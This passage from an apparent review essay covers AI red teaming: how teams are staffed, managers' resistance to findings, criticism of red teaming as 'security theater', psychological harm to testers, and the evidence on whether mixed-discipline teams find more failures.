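The researchers also argue that training shaped how participants understood the task. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, an approach the study associates with reinforcement learning. The other two treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text, which is closer to traditional language processing. The numbers do not support this explanation very well. Only four participants described their expertise as machine learning or reinforcement learning, while 14 named language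 models or language processing, so most of the language specialists must also have taken the search approach. The sample included no one from another field, so the study cannot show what a sociologist or a physician would have done.

### When managers want the red team to lose

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is closer to corporate practice. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work, including company staff, contractors, university researchers and a risk specialist who advised a government project. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women. The paper gives the type of organisation for only 15 of them, six of whom worked on AI risks inside technology companies.

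Participants said that red teaming usually began after the software was built, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding was most expensive to fix. In one project, testers broke into the systems behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might attract attention on social media, but ordered the team to stop when the scale of the weakness became clear. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should be allowed to win.

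The researchers call this "organizational resistance". They use "organizational mediocracy" for companies that do just enough to satisfy a regulator. For example, one outside expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms from his client and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company did not want to be the worst in the industry at AI safety but would settle for being "the second least" compliant.

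They also found that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for the faults the developers already expected, a tendency they call inertia. This complicates the Defense Science Board's praise for a red team with access to details of the submarines it was studying. Access helps testers find weaknesses, but testers in close contact with the designers can also pick up the designers' assumptions.

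Hiring a specialist did not always help, either. One company asked psychologists to advise on a therapy chatbot, and they recommended standard questionnaires. These worked well enough in a clinic, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot asked the questions, and the company had to shorten the questionnaires. The psychologists did not understand how the AI worked. A psychologist on a red team would face a similar problem and would need time to learn how people talk to chatbots.

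The study is small, and some of its most striking claims rest on one or two accounts. Ren and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to suggest others, so some may have known each other and shared the same complaints. Practices in China may also differ from those at Microsoft or Google. Still, the study identifies a problem that recruiting from every relevant profession would not solve, which is that a red team's managers may want it to fail.

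### The charge of "security theater"

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues applied the term to AI red teaming after examining 104 research papers and six exercises that companies or organisers had made public. The exercises included the tests of Bing Chat and GPT-4, Anthropic's work with crowdworkers, and the public event at DEF CON.

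All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developers to withhold the model. Only three resulted in published examples of what the testers had found. It was often unclear what the developers had fixed, or whether the fixes had worked.

The accusation is narrower than the phrase suggests, because the researchers object to treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI. They accept that companies may do effective work in private, and note that red teaming exposed problems that more systematic tests had apparently missed. The researchers had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. Their six cases leave out DALL-E 2, whose outside testers persuaded OpenAI to begin with a limited release, so red teams have sometimes had more influence than this sample implies.

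Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what is harmful, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with risks that they thought everyone would recognise, such as the release of private information. They think researchers have spent too much effort on dissentive risks. But people from different backgrounds are most likely to disagree about these risks, so if companies do test for them, who is on the team matters more.

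They expected internal teams to be reluctant to recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outsiders might recommend it but couldn't enforce it. They suggested combining the two and requiring companies to disclose the recommendations. Their questions for organisers included how expertise is distributed across the team and what blind spots its composition might create. Public documents don't show that any company in this history has answered those two questions in full for its standing team.

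In Fast Company Middle East's *We need a better way to find AI’s dangerous flaws*, three outside academics similarly complained that they could not find out how large Microsoft's team was or what share of the development budget it received. They proposed paying outsiders to test products after release and publishing all the results, which would rule out confidentiality agreements at that stage.

Majumdar and colleagues object instead that AI companies have reduced red teaming, originally an exercise in critical thinking, to a hunt for flaws in finished models. They want red teaming to start before anyone builds the system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. Engineers would examine the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulations, ethicists raise conflicts of values, and specialists consider the effects in their own fields.

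This paper makes the most explicit case for a team drawn from many professions, but it is conceptual and does not report a trial of such a team. Its authors also concede that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI. The accounts from China support their complaint about timing. A lawyer who joins a week before launch can point out that a product is illegal in some country, but by then the company has already paid to develop it.

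### How the companies' work answers the critics

Microsoft's red team includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, which partly addresses the complaint that red teamers only know computing. It doesn't address the complaint about independence, because all three work for Microsoft.

The case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2025 are a better response to the charge that red teaming is theatre. They describe particular attacks, including some that succeeded, in enough detail for outsiders to see what Microsoft's team did. Most of the products the team tested included more than a model, so the criticism that red teams look only at models fits Microsoft less well than it fits many academic papers. But Microsoft selected the case studies, and they seldom show how often a product failed or whether its owners fixed the problem.

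Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark uses the same questions for each model so that people can compare the scores. A red team looks for failures nobody has listed yet, and changes its approach as it learns about the product. It would therefore be unfair to require two red teams to produce comparable numbers, as some critics seem to want.

If red teaming is not a measurement, as the reply holds, a company cannot use it to show that a product is safe. A report with few findings might mean that the product was good, that the testers had too little time, or that nobody on the team knew where to look. Companies that cite their red teams as reassurance at a product launch are using red teaming for a purpose that, by Microsoft's own description, it does not serve.

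### Harm to the testers

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that testers' mental health is a workplace safety issue. They think red teaming may be hard on people in a way that content moderation is not. A moderator reviews abuse that someone else wrote, whereas a red teamer may have to play a racist or a trafficker, coax the model into helping, record the result and start again.

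Much of their evidence is indirect. They cite research on war veterans and slaughterhouse workers to show that taking part in harm can affect people differently from seeing it. A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is more relevant. Participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew that nobody was being hurt. When the learner communicated only by text, the stress was weaker but still measurable. Working with a chatbot is more like the text version, but stress during an experiment is very different from a lasting illness.

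In interviews and press accounts, red teamers describe guilt, nightmares, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. These accounts show that some testers suffer, but not how many. Anthropic's crowdworkers reported feeling positive about the task, but they chose their own topics and worked in short sessions, which a full-time tester may not be able to do. Pendse's paper and Gillespie's essay share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, so their agreement about the risk is not entirely independent.

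Besides OpenAI's advice on supporting testers and Anthropic's content warnings, the record includes safeguards from a Google DeepMind study described below. The researchers built in rest, let testers opt out, and paid by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush. Ren and colleagues, however, found that most of their participants' companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman also said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, after men found it distressing and left or changed jobs. That is one person's account of one workplace, but it shows that a team's composition can change for reasons unrelated to expertise.

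Nobody visited the therapists on call at the DEF CON event, but Gillespie and colleagues criticise the inference that the event was therefore safe. Employees may avoid counselling if they fear for their jobs, and an employer that monitors its testers' moods is also keeping them under surveillance. The researchers call for studies of which safeguards work.

This affects who should be on a team. A person who has faced a particular kind of abuse may recognise it sooner than a colleague who has not, but may find it more painful to spend the day prompting a chatbot to produce it. Companies that recruit people for their life experience ask more of them than of a hacker who tests for leaked passwords.

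### Does a mixed team find more?

No published study seems to have compared an interdisciplinary red team with a single-discipline one on the same AI product under the same conditions, so the claim that interdisciplinary teams work better rests on arguments and individual cases.

The closest study is *STAR*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, including Mikel Rodriguez, who ran DeepMind's security team. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 adversarial conversations with a Google model. Each tester's instructions were generated from a template and included the rule to make the model break and, for hate speech or stereotypes, the group to target. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on particular groups, and outsiders carried out the other half.

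Two people then rated, on a four-point scale, whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those on public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, raters normally belonged to the group under attack. The researchers also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison, and report that matching raters to the group produced "more sensitive annotations".

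So a rater's background can affect whether a team recognises a failure. Earlier studies cited in the paper also found that race, gender and region influence what people consider objectionable. This is decent evidence for using varied judges, but much weaker evidence for an interdisciplinary team, because the comparison concerned ethnicity and gender, not professions, and the testers worked individually. More sensitive ratings are not necessarily more accurate, although members of the targeted group have a good claim to be the ones who decide.

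The same paper allows a rough comparison of what different groups test. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from four sources by subject: their own DeepMind study, Anthropic's crowdworkers, the DEF CON event, and users who had flagged a bad response from a Google system. Anthropic's workers often asked for help with malicious acts, DEF CON participants asked about passwords and mathematics, and the DeepMind testers mostly discussed race and gender, as their instructions required.

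About 44% of real users' flagged conversations fell into two categories, one mainly about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images. Those categories made up less than 1% of the red-team conversations. This suggests that three very different groups of testers had neglected the same ordinary uses. It does not prove that they missed serious harms, because some of the flagged responses were probably just unhelpful. The instructions, incentives and models also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much depended on the people.

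*The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021), a larger comparison from computer security, analysed 208 sessions of a tabletop game with 948 players. Over four rounds, each team had a budget to spend on defences such as firewalls, staff training and software upgrades to protect a small hydroelectric company. Half the teams mixed professions, including lawyers, managers, police officers and security specialists. The mixed teams did no better than teams from a single background, and security specialists did no better than anyone else.

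However, the players were choosing defences, not looking for flaws, and the game had a fixed script of attacks. A varied team has less to contribute when the designers have already decided which dangers exist. The sessions also took place at workplaces and conferences, without random assignment to teams, so the mixed teams may have differed from the others in experience. The result is a reason not to assume that variety always helps, but it is weak evidence about testing a chatbot.

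A proper experiment would also have to separate finding more failures from finding different ones. Suppose a product has 20 security flaws and 20 ways of harming a distressed user. A hacker has a 50% chance of finding each security flaw and a 10% chance of finding each of the other failures, and a psychologist has the reverse chances. If they all work independently, two hackers will find about 15 security flaws and four other failures, or 19 in total. A hacker and a psychologist will find about 11 of each, or 22 in total.

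The mixed team finds more overall but misses four security flaws that the hackers would have caught. Whether that is better depends on the product and on how serious the failures are. The numbers are invented, and a real hacker and psychologist might also learn from each other, but a company with a fixed number of jobs faces this choice each time it hires. A company that can add a psychologist without giving up a hacker avoids the choice, but it then can't easily tell whether the team improved because of the new profession or because it had one more person.

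*The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2022) describes a plan to study whether diversity affects the outcome of a risk analysis in the neighbouring field of cybersecurity. It proposes surveys, controlled experiments with computer scientists, and interviews with practitioners, but reports no results.
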